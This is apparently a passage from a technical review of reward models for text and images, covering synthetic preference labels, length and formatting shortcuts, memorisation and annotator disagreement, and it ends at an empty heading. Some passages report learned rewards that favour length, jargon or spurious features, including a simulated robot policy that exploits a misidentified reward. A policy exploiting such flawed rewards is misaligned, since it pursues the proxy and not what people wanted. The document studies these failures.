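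Li and colleagues studied this with reward models that score text about images. They took human-written image captions as the chosen answers and produced the rejected ones with simple rules, so nobody had to compare the two. In most experiments they froze the backbone, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, and trained only a linear head. The head's input is an intermediate layer, averaged over the answer's tokens, and the smallest version has 2,048 weights. They used human preference labels only to choose the layer.

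### The ideal score is a log-ratio

Suppose the chosen answers come from a distribution P and the rejected answers come independently from another distribution, Q. For a training pair that contains answers a and b, the probability that a was chosen and b rejected is proportional to P(a)Q(b), and the probability of the reverse is proportional to P(b)Q(a).

The ideal score difference is the log of the odds that a is the chosen answer, which here is

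log [P(a)Q(b) / P(b)Q(a)] = log [P(a)/Q(a)] − log [P(b)/Q(b)]

Giving every answer y the score log [P(y)/Q(y)] achieves this for all pairs at once. An answer therefore scores highly if it is more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. With coin-flip labels, P and Q are the same, so every answer gets the same score.

If 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones contain a list, the reward model should score an answer with a list higher than one without by log 16, or 2.77. The calculation is the same whether lists make answers better or worse.

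The formula describes an ideal model that can give any answer any score, which a linear head can only approximate. With a simple penalty on large weights, the best head's weights point along the average difference between chosen and rejected features, with pairs it still ranks wrongly counting more. The training pairs were also not fully independent, because Li and colleagues compared each of the eight chosen captions in a batch with all eight rejected ones. As a result, only one comparison in eight set a caption against an edited copy of itself. In an example with the same 80% and 20% shares, these comparisons reduce the ideal score difference from log 16 to log 11.

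### Easy labels and poor judges

The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter backbone. The third column gives accuracy on new pairs made by the same rule, and the last gives accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of human-verified comparisons.

| Rejected answers | Trained part | New pairs of the same kind | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of other images | Whole model | 99% | 55.9% |
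| Edited captions, several kinds of edit | Whole model | – | 58.2% |
| Captions with one detail changed | Head | 82.0% | 67.3% |
| Captions with every editable detail changed | Head | 99.6% | 68.1% |
| A model's captions of the same image | Head | – | 36.0% |
| Answers that an AI judge ranked lower | Head | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| None (untrained model, ranking by likelihood) | None | – | 56.3% |

A model's accuracy on the kind of label it was trained to predict is a poor indicator of how well it judges answers. Changing 13.6 details per caption instead of one made the training task much easier but hardly affected the benchmark score. Captions of other images were almost as easy to reject, but the model trained on them scored 0.4 percentage points below the untrained one. That difference is within sampling error, so the training was useless overall but not clearly harmful.

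Li and colleagues argue that the model trained on mismatched captions learned a shortcut based on length and style. In the benchmark's safety and bias category, where accuracy depends heavily on a model's preference about length, that model scored 22.4%, while the one trained on edited captions of the same image scored 45.1%. However, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored only 19.1% in this category, so the mismatched captions may not have caused the low score.

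The log-ratio explains why mismatched captions teach so little about accuracy. If the rejected caption belongs to a random other image, the ideal score is

log [p(caption | image) / p(caption)]

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how strongly a caption is associated with an image. Li and colleagues give a simplified example in which each caption has a topic and is either accurate or inaccurate. If 90% of captions are accurate whatever the image and topic, accuracy is equally common on both sides of the ratio and cancels out, leaving only the topic.

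A caption's accuracy depends on the image, since "a red fence" is right for only some pictures. An ideal model would therefore learn something about fence colours even from mismatched captions. But a model that recognises the topic already ranks nearly every pair correctly, so the remaining loss is probably too small for it to learn much about colours.

### Learning who wrote the answer

In another experiment, the chosen caption was written by a person and the rejected one by a language model. Both described the same image, so authorship now separated the two sides instead of topic. The trained head scored 36.0% on the benchmark, far below chance. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to tell human writing from model writing. Both answers in a benchmark pair come from models, and the features that suggested a human author tended to appear in the worse answer. Reversing all the head's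 scores would have given about 64%, so it ranked answers consistently, but not by quality.

The head also did worse than random choice in Best-of-N selection. Across four tests in which it picked one of 16 captions, 41.4 to 43.2% of its picks mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 37.0 to 40.6% of random picks.

Human labels can favour a similar shortcut. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated video, reports that 74.1 to 78.2% of the labels in preference benchmarks can be predicted from which two generators made the clips alone. VideoReward, a model trained on human preferences, gave two generators from its training data higher win rates than human raters did, and gave two unfamiliar generators lower ones. This shortcut is partly related to quality, because some generators are better than others, but it fails on new generators.

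### Changing one fact

A rule can teach something about quality if it changes quality and nothing else. For example, Li and colleagues took a caption about two brown horses beside a red fence and made the fence blue. The author, style and length stay the same, so a model can learn only which caption fits the image.

The reward model can learn to favor accuracy even if some originals are inaccurate. In the simplified example, 90% of the originals are accurate, and each rejected copy has its accuracy flipped. The accurate version should then score higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The inaccurate originals act like a swap rate of 10%.

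Their main recipe mixes such changes with reordered sentences, endings taken from other captions and a small share of entirely mismatched captions. On the 4-billion-parameter backbone, it raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench from 57.1 to 72.4%. Length preferences distort that total, but accuracy also rose from 50.7 to 63.3% on the five categories that Li and colleagues consider more reliable. On a second benchmark, it rose from 52.5 to 68.0%. The head on the 32-billion-parameter backbone beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by 6.6 points on the second benchmark.

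The heads detected more than the presence of an edit. The 2-billion-parameter model's head preferred the original caption at least 93% of the time when the edit introduced an error, but only 51.2% of the time when the edit kept the caption true. Still, it could not identify the most truthful of 16 real captions, and its picks were no better than the captions the policy wrote by always choosing the most likely next token.

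That limit also follows from the log-ratio, because a policy's real mistakes may look nothing like a changed colour word. Li and colleagues therefore trained a head on the policy's own outputs, which an automatic checker had sorted into correct and wrong. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image was 5.1 points lower among the selected captions than among those the policy produced by always choosing the likeliest token. But accuracy on the second benchmark dropped from 67.9% to 61.5%.

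Even two sets of edits made by the same rules can produce different rewards. Li and colleagues trained one head on the edits that changed an image-matching model's score most and another on those that changed it least. On the reliable categories, the heads scored almost the same, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On the second benchmark, the head trained on the largest score changes was 6.4 points better at spotting hallucinations, while the other was 6.6 points better on reasoning.

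### Short answers at one size, long answers at another

The heads learned a preference about length, although the main recipe was not designed to teach one. The correlation between score and length was −0.57 with the 2-billion-parameter backbone and +0.44 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

About two thirds of the rejected captions were the same length as their originals and the rest were shorter, so rejected captions were about 5% shorter on average. If anything, this should have favoured longer answers, yet the smaller model scored shorter ones higher. Most comparisons in a batch are between captions of different images, and these comparisons don't force the weight on length to be zero.

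Giving the chosen and rejected captions the same overall mix of lengths wouldn't guarantee that the log-ratio is independent of length. Suppose half the captions on each side are long, but the chosen ones are mostly long for outdoor scenes and mostly short for indoor scenes, while the rejected ones follow the opposite pattern. The log-ratio would still depend on length, in opposite directions for the two kinds of scene. To remove that dependence, the two sides must have the same mix of lengths for each kind of content.

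The opposite signs are strong evidence against a universal default of "longer is better". The backbones belong to the same family and the recipe was the same, though the heads took input from different layers. The length preference doesn't follow a simple trend with model size either. In the length-sensitive safety and bias category, the heads scored 99.8% at 2 billion parameters, 95.1% at 4 billion, 18.7% at 8 billion and 74.2% at 32 billion.

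Here the sign seems to depend on the backbone and the layer, whereas coin-flip labels should make it vary from run to run. Li and colleagues checked two sizes, and at each one accuracy in this category varied by only about one percentage point across eight random seeds. Several runs on one backbone could therefore give the same sign for length without predicting the sign on another backbone.

### Web pages and their continuations

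In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to text. They cut mathematical web pages into a 512-token opening and a 1,024-token continuation. The true continuation was the chosen answer, and continuations of other pages in the same batch were the rejected ones. Because all continuations had the same number of tokens, the reward model could not use length to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. An extra term in the loss kept the scores close to zero. Without this term, Best-of-N selection improved for small N but became worse than random choice as N grew.

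Training on only 11 million tokens raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points on average and 16.1 points in mathematics. Most questions in the benchmark have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing should score about 25%. Fan and colleagues tested five untrained heads on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the heads averaged about 26%. After training, the same model reached 36.2%. These accuracies don't show whether the untrained heads favoured length or style.

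Next, they used a trained reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to train two Llama policies. As a control, they repeated this with the same reward model before training.

| Policy and test | Before | Untrained reward model | Web-trained reward model | Better of two Skywork models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 26.8% | 39.9% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
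| 8B, MATH | 42.3% | 42.8% | 43.7% | 46.5% |
| 8B, GSM8K | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

The web-trained model beat the untrained one in all four cases, but by only 0.7 to 2.1 points. Fan and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that the learned reward produced the gains. For the smaller policy on MATH, however, the untrained model accounted for 13.1 of the 15.2 points gained, so most of that improvement did not depend on the labels.

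Continuations of other pages taught the model something useful even though they resemble captions of other images. Fan and colleagues argue that this is because their rejected texts share the topic, tone and formatting of the true continuation, which forces the model to check whether a text follows from the opening. Mathematics may also help, because whether an answer of 16 feet is right depends on the problem. Correctness is therefore part of the association between a problem and its solution and doesn't cancel out of the ratio. Neither explanation has been tested directly across the two studies, which also differ in data, models and benchmarks.

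### Mismatched answers as extra training data

Singhal and colleagues used mismatched answers to make reward models less dependent on length. They kept all the real preference pairs and added 25% more. In each added pair, the chosen answer had lost its original comparison, and the rejected answer was a winning answer to a different prompt. The added labels therefore favoured relevance to the prompt over quality.

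| Dataset | Pair accuracy, standard | Pair accuracy, with added pairs | Length correlation, standard | Length correlation, with added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 62.5% | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Stack | 70% | 72.6% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The length correlation fell on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The accuracy gain on Stack is too large to be chance variation in its 10,000 test pairs, but the gain on WebGPT could easily be due to chance.

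Part of the effect may come from reversing the roles of winners and losers. Winning answers tend to be longer, so the added pairs reward shorter answers on average. At the start of training, these pairs cancel about a quarter of the average push towards length. But they cancel the same share of the push towards anything else winners have in common, including quality, so the reversal can't explain why length became less important relative to other features.

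More likely, the models learn from the added pairs to reward relevance to the prompt. Their scores then vary with relevance as well as length, which weakens their correlation with length, and accuracy can rise if annotators also care about relevance. Singhal and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but they found that their models fitted the added pairs with high confidence, as expected for such an easy distinction.

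Li and colleagues trained their model only on mismatched captions, so nothing in the data taught it to choose between two answers on the right topic. Four fifths of the pairs that Singhal and colleagues used were real comparisons, which taught the model the distinctions that the added pairs left out. Fan and colleagues saw a similar benefit from combining the two kinds of data. Ordinary preference training improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 10.4 points on RewardBench 2 if the model had first trained on web continuations, and by 6.5 points if it had not.

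A weaker correlation between reward and length did not always lead to shorter answers. On WebGPT, policies trained against the augmented reward models wrote 139 tokens on average instead of 230, and simulated judges rated the quality about the same. On Stack, the length hardly changed and the judges preferred the new policy 58% of the time. On RLCD, answers grew from 94 to 112 tokens, and the judges preferred the new policy only 44% of the time.

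## Why do length and style outlast subtler qualities when the signal is weak?

Real preference labels slightly favor longer and more heavily formatted answers. When a reward model can detect little else about an answer, this bias can determine most of its rankings. Length is also a simple feature, so a model can estimate its weight from noisy labels, while subtler qualities need far more data. This explanation fits most of the evidence from real datasets without assuming that the model had any preference before training.

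### How a slight tilt decides most rankings

Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that their reward models' scores correlated with length much more strongly than the labels did. The last column below expresses each length correlation as a rate, assuming that scores and lengths are normally distributed.

| Dataset | Labels that favour the longer answer | Length correlation | Longer answer scores higher |
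|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | about 76% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | about 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | about 73% |

The comparison is rough because the correlations come from newly sampled answers, while the label rates come from the datasets' own pairs. Still, the gap looks like amplification, and the models may have given length too much weight.

A slight preference for longer answers in the labels can make a reward model favor the longer answer every time. Suppose a model could only tell which of two answers was longer. On WebGPT, where the labels favor the longer answer 55.7% of the time, the model would minimize its loss by scoring that answer log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23, higher. This modest gap matches the labels exactly, yet the longer answer now wins every comparison. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 55.7% of the time, always guessing heads gives the most correct guesses.

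Uniform label noise at a swap rate of e shrinks the gap by the factor 1 − 2e but doesn't change the ranking. At a swap rate of 45%, only 50.6% of the WebGPT labels would favour the longer answer, and the ideal gap would be 0.02. A model that scored answers only by length would still rank the longer one first every time.

Length has less influence on a reward model that learns other features. Of the three datasets, WebGPT has labels that favor longer answers the least, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length, and that model was the least accurate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models develop strong length preferences when they fail to find clear features in most of their training data.

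*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured how few labels it takes to create a preference for formatting. The researchers removed every pair containing the format being tested from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers were identical except that the chosen one had bold text or a list. They trained each reward model for one pass over the data and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

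| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The smallest dose, at most about 100 pairs, was enough to create a clear preference for lists. At 0.7%, a training batch of 128 pairs contained about one added pair on average. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the first two rises for bold text are uncertain, but the jump to 88% is not.

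These pairs all favoured the same format, and no other pair in the data contradicted them. In an ordinary dataset, some formatted answers win and others lose, so a few hundred extra pairs would have less effect. The experiment still shows that a feature can strongly affect a reward model's scores even if the answers differ on it in very few training pairs.

### One direction against a thousand

Uniform noise shrinks the signals for length and quality by the same factor, so it isn't obvious why length should outlast quality. One possible reason is that length is a single feature, whereas quality may depend on many small ones.

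Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and length typically changes score differences by 0.3. Quality also contributes 0.3 in total, but it is spread evenly over 1,000 principal directions, so each contributes about 0.0095. By the earlier linear calculation, the fitted noise in each direction is typically 0.02. The length signal is well above this noise, while the quality signal in each direction is below it.

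A training procedure that discourages unreliable weights would ideally keep a fraction of each fitted weight equal to signal² / (signal² + noise²):

| | Clean labels | 40% of labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Length signal | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Fraction of length weight kept | 99.6% | 90% |
| Signal in each quality direction | 0.0095 | 0.0019 |
| Fraction of quality weights kept | 18% | 0.9% |

The swaps cut both signals to a fifth. Shrinkage then preserves most of the remaining length signal but almost none of the quality signal. Weight penalties and early stopping have a similar but cruder effect. Without any of these, the noise from the 1,000 quality directions would add up to about 0.63 and overwhelm the length signal too, so the scores would be mostly random.

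These numbers are invented, and a strong backbone may represent quality in fewer directions. A new head on the frozen Qwen backbone described earlier needed at most 1,600 labels to judge answers fairly well. If stronger backbones do represent quality this way, their reward models should depend less on length when labels are noisy. The mechanism also requires labels that correlate at least slightly with length. Coin-flip labels don't, so shrinkage has no length signal to preserve.

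### Features that are easy to read

Models may also rely on some features because they are easy to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how well it predicts the labels, from its availability, whatever makes a model use it more than the statistics alone would justify. For example, earlier work found that networks rely more on features with a linear relation to the labels than on ones that need a more complicated transformation. Counting words is simpler than checking a proof, which takes many steps.

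In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) changed how easy a feature was to read. They trained small networks to predict preferences between recordings of simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The network received every measurement needed to tell whether the robot had scratched properly, and it ranked 92.8% of new pairs correctly. But a policy trained on its reward succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for a policy trained on the true reward.

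The team then added one input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched. The network's other inputs already contained this information, but the new input made it easier to use, and the resulting policy did much better. This is stronger evidence for availability than a correlation would be, but it comes from a small network in a simulation, and quite different features may be easy for a language model to use.

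Reward models for text can also fall back on length when they can't judge an answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at picking the correct answer. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the correct answers in a wordier style, which brought their average to 477 words. The same reward model now usually scored the correct answers higher, presumably because they were longer and not because it had become better at mathematics.

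Formatting can also distinguish chosen from rejected answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines preference pairs written by language models. Length predicted the chosen answer in pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families, but not in those from Olmo 2. But a simple classifier that used only formatting features such as bold text, and not length, could tell chosen from rejected answers in the two sets studied most closely. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% in one set and 100% in the other. The paper did not alter these features during training, so it doesn't show how much a model would rely on them.

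To look for easily learned features, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and averaged each training pair's margin over the last four. The margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Most margins stayed near zero. Where the margin was large and positive, the longer answer had usually been preferred, and where it was large and negative, the longer answer had usually been rejected. The models' confident predictions therefore usually favored the longer answer, whether or not it was the preferred one.

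They infer that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs may have a disproportionate effect on training. The margins alone can't establish this, because any model whose scores follow length will produce the same pattern, including one that learned a little about length from every pair. A follow-up provides better evidence. They removed the pairs with margins near zero, trained on the rest, and found the same overall pattern of margins, so the remaining pairs were enough to produce it.

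### Memorised exceptions

Some winning answers are shorter than their rivals. A model can fit these cases by learning when brevity is better, or it can keep its length rule and memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tried to tell which happens by using counterfactual memorisation. For a single pair, this is

memorisation = average P(label) when the pair is in the training data − average P(label) when it is not

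where P(label) is the reward model's predicted chance of the recorded label. If a model predicts a pair correctly only after training on it, the difference is large. If it has learned a general rule that covers the pair, the difference is small.

To estimate both averages, the team trained 25 reward models per dataset, each on a different subset. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. Each subset included all of a person's judgements or none of them, so a model couldn't learn that person's taste from one pair and apply it to another. The backbone was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

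The PRISM dataset has 57,900 pairs of answers from 21 language models, which people rated on a scale from 1 to 100. Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs of answers from a single model, and people picked the best of four answers. The researchers described the differences within each pair using 84 features, such as length, emotion and politeness, and information about the users and models. They trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores from these differences and estimated how much each group of features contributed.

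| Features of length and complexity | Average contribution, pair in training data | Average contribution, pair held out |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 0.10 | 0.20 |

These features mattered about twice as much for unseen pairs as for familiar ones. The reward models tended to predict the label without having seen the pair when the chosen answer was longer or more complex, but they usually had to memorise it when the chosen answer was shorter or simpler. In PRISM, the chosen answers in highly memorised pairs were often very brief, some only one word long. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that models memorise violations of the length rule but still follow it on new pairs.

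This result follows partly from how memorisation is calculated. Suppose a model has memorised every training pair and gives each label a probability of 0.95. On unseen pairs, it gives the label 0.8 when the longer answer won and 0.3 when the shorter one did. Memorisation is the difference between the trained and unseen probabilities, so it is 0.15 when the longer answer won and 0.65 when the shorter one did. Any rule that a model applies to unseen pairs will make exceptions to that rule look memorised, wherever the rule came from. The result therefore shows that the models used length, but not that they had a built-in bias towards it.

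Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after the first of three training passes, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The extra passes were included to study memorisation. In ordinary single-pass training, a model would memorise fewer exceptions and get more of them wrong.

Verhoeven and colleagues present the results as associations, not causes. Each pair was held out only five times, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter backbone gave similar results. However, in the appendix, the length and complexity features by themselves explain at most 1% of the variation in the scores. That is hard to reconcile with their large contributions in the full analysis, so the size of the length effect remains uncertain.

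Other features mattered more than length. In PRISM, the strongest was which language model wrote each answer, and the reward models had to memorise cases in which a usually unpopular model won. In Community Alignment, they memorised judgements from users who joined in a second wave of recruitment. Length seems to belong to a larger class of features that predict labels within a dataset and are easier to learn than the reasons behind people's choices.

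### When a feature gets the credit for quality

A feature can predict people's choices even if they don't care about it. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate of two answers and are indifferent to jargon. If 60% of accurate answers and 40% of inaccurate ones contain jargon, then when only one answer in a pair contains it, annotators will choose that answer 69% of the time. A reward model that can't recognise accuracy will learn to reward jargon, while one that recognises accuracy perfectly will ignore it.

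More labels of the same kind wouldn't correct the first model, because its prediction about jargon is right. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, however much of it there is, and that surface features often carry some information about quality and correlate with one another.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested models on pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Because rewriting can change an answer in other ways, they also rewrote the comparison version. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote served as the human preference.

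Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with about half for random choice. Reward models disagreed more than 50% of the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for structure, which people also liked. Across the five features, the average correlation with preferences was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

Both figures come from the rewritten pairs, so they don't compare what the model learned with what its training labels contained. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. So the training labels favored structure and jargon, as the models did. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, which isolated it, as one would expect if jargon in ordinary answers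 accompanies something they value.

A further experiment supports the view that labels drive these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated one feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for structure and flattery, which the models had not overvalued before.

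### What is left for a pretrained default to explain?

Reward models can pick up irrelevant features without pretraining. Tien and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers from random starting weights. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the training data contained a slight correlation between reward and joint speed. The learned reward favoured speed, and the resulting policy folded the arm and spun it. When the team removed such distractor features from the input, the policies improved.

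The team simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator, including one who chose the wrong recording 10% of the time. With these noisy labels, policy performance dropped sharply, although accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. In situations like the training data, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward, by one distance measure, than those learned from perfect labels, but they were further from it in the situations that the policies reached. None of this can come from a pretrained default, since there was no pretrained model.

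For language models, the most direct check is to remove the tilt. The reward model trained with no added pairs in the formatting experiment comes close to this. None of its training pairs contained a list, so any preference about lists should come mostly from its backbone and random head. It scored the list version higher 51% of the time. The backbone, an instruction-following Llama, often used lists in its own answers, but that tendency evidently didn't carry over to the reward model. The 57.5% for bold text is about two standard errors above 50%, so it could reflect a weak default or chance.

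Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data for length by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one.

| Dataset | Pair accuracy, standard | Pair accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, standard | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
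| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The balanced WebGPT model's accuracy was barely above chance, so it had learned almost nothing about quality from its labels. If its LLaMA backbone had supplied a strong default preference for length, the model should have favored longer answers, but it slightly favored shorter ones. This is one dataset and apparently one run, but it shows that very weak labels don't always lead to a preference for longer answers.

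RLCD is the exception and the best candidate for a default. But all three models used the same kind of backbone, so anyone proposing a default would have to explain why only one of them kept its preference. A simpler explanation is that RLCD's labels came from prompt instructions. Answers written to be unhelpful may be vague or lack detail even when they are long. A reward model that learned to favour detail would then score longer answers higher whenever they contained more detail. Nobody has tested this explanation.

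Whether a reward model favours long or short answers also depends on its training data. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because a short refusal is often the safest answer. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise wordy answers, even correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness and seem to have overcorrected. Length is easy for a model to detect, which may explain why it matters so often, but not why one model rewards long answers and another penalises them.

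A tilt in the labels therefore explains most of these results without assuming a pretrained default. It can't explain the length correlation Wu found after swapping half the labels, or the mild preference for elaborate answers that Afsharrad and colleagues' model showed after training on random ratings. Those labels had no systematic tilt to amplify, so these preferences need another explanation, such as the starting model or chance.

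## How close do real preference labels come to carrying no information?

Few real preference datasets have labels that are close to random overall, but many contain large groups of pairs whose labels are. Annotators usually agree when one answer is clearly better, but agreement can fall to little better than chance when two similarly strong systems wrote the answers or when an annotator has only a slight preference.

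### What 63% agreement implies

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time with the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF, the dataset in Wu's experiments. Random labelling would produce 50% agreement. The researchers had judged the workers mainly by the quality of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement.

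To turn an agreement rate into a swap rate, suppose each pair has one right answer, and two raters independently miss it at rates e₁ and e₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A satisfies

2A − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

If the raters are equally noisy and their agreement rate is A, each has an error rate of (1 − √(2A − 1))/2. At 63% agreement, 24.5% of the labels are wrong, which is equivalent to swapping that share of them. If the researchers never made mistakes, every disagreement would be a crowdworker's error, so 37% of the crowdworkers' labels would be wrong.

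Wu infers an error rate of 10 to 15% from the same 63%. But if the crowdworkers were wrong only 15% of the time, the researchers would have to be wrong 31% of the time, which seems unlikely. If 24.5% of the labels were already wrong, swapping another 30% would leave about 40% wrong. The test labels presumably contain similar errors, so even a perfect judge of quality would reach a pair accuracy of only about 75.5%.

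The 50 people in Wu's own annotation study agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels even less often, 56.1% of the time. If both sets of labels were equally noisy, each would have an error rate of 33%. But if 24.5% of the original labels are wrong, Wu's participants must have been wrong 38% of the time, so the low agreement may be due more to their errors than to errors in the dataset. Wu also asked them which response was better, whereas the original workers judged some conversations on helpfulness and honesty and others on harm.

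### Uniform noise or a mixture?

The conversion assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, some pairs might be so clear that everyone gets them right, while the rest are coin flips. The share of clear pairs is then 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. At 63% agreement, 26% of pairs would be clear and 74% would be coin flips, so 37% of all labels would be wrong, compared with 24.5% if all pairs were equally hard.

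Agreement varied widely across three other studies in which annotators had to choose one of two answers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models.

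| Labels compared | Agreement | Swap rate if all pairs are equally noisy | Share of coin-flip pairs if the rest are clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 24.5% | 74% |
| HH-RLHF, Wu's participants and existing labels | 56.1% | 33% | 88% |
| Safe RLHF, overall preference | 61.65% | 26% | 77% |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 17% | 57% |
| Short stories | 51.9% | 40% | 96% |

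The truth probably lies between the last two columns. Three labels per pair aren't enough to tell where, because with three labels the agreement rate determines the share of unanimous pairs. At least four labels per pair are needed, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets keep each annotator's labels. The story study had seven readers and mentions three pairs on which all of them agreed. Coin flips would produce about one such pair in 60, so this is only weak evidence that a few pairs were clear.

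The accuracy a reward model can reach depends on which kind of noise its labels contain. The study of research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on accuracy for a model trained on its labels, which is right if the disagreement comes entirely from coin-flip pairs. If the noise is uniform, a perfect judge would match 83% of individual labels, because it would add no errors of its own.

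Agreement rates also depend on how many options annotators have. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels, and all three agreed on 39.18% of the samples. Any two therefore agreed about 57% of the time, which is close to the figure for Wu's participants. But random choice among four labels would produce only 25% agreement, or somewhat more if annotators use some labels more often than others.

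### Disagreement without mistakes

Suppose half of all annotators always prefer brief answers and the other half always prefer detailed ones. Two annotators picked at random would agree only half the time, so the formula would give a swap rate of 50% even though nobody made a mistake.

A standard reward model's input doesn't include who provided each label, so these labels are as uninformative to it about length as coin flips. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but here it would only measure the split more precisely. If the input also identified who provided each label, the model could predict every choice.

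In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such disagreements in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

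The researchers read 50 of these divided pairs from each dataset and recorded possible causes of the disagreement, often more than one per pair. They cited the level of detail in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They cited errors in the answers in only 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste, not annotator error. However, most pairs that people agree on also differ in length or format, so such a difference doesn't prove that taste caused the disagreement.

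The story study provides more direct evidence of stable tastes. Each pair had one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training, and the readers didn't know which was which. One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time. Sixty coin flips would typically come up heads within about 6.5 percentage points of 50% of the time, so this reader clearly had a consistent preference for something.

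People may also agree about each quality but weigh the qualities differently. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when people judged the two separately.

Random inconsistency also makes labels less informative. Stable differences in taste can't explain why people disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information. Ten of them judged 75 comparisons again three days later and preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time. If their two judgements were equally noisy, each had an error rate of 20%. Some changes may not have been full reversals, because the scale also allowed "about the same".

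A reward model's scores may not show which pairs people disagreed on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. The average difference between its scores for the two responses in a pair was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they disagreed, and 0.86 where most saw a tie.

### Swaps that annotators didn't notice

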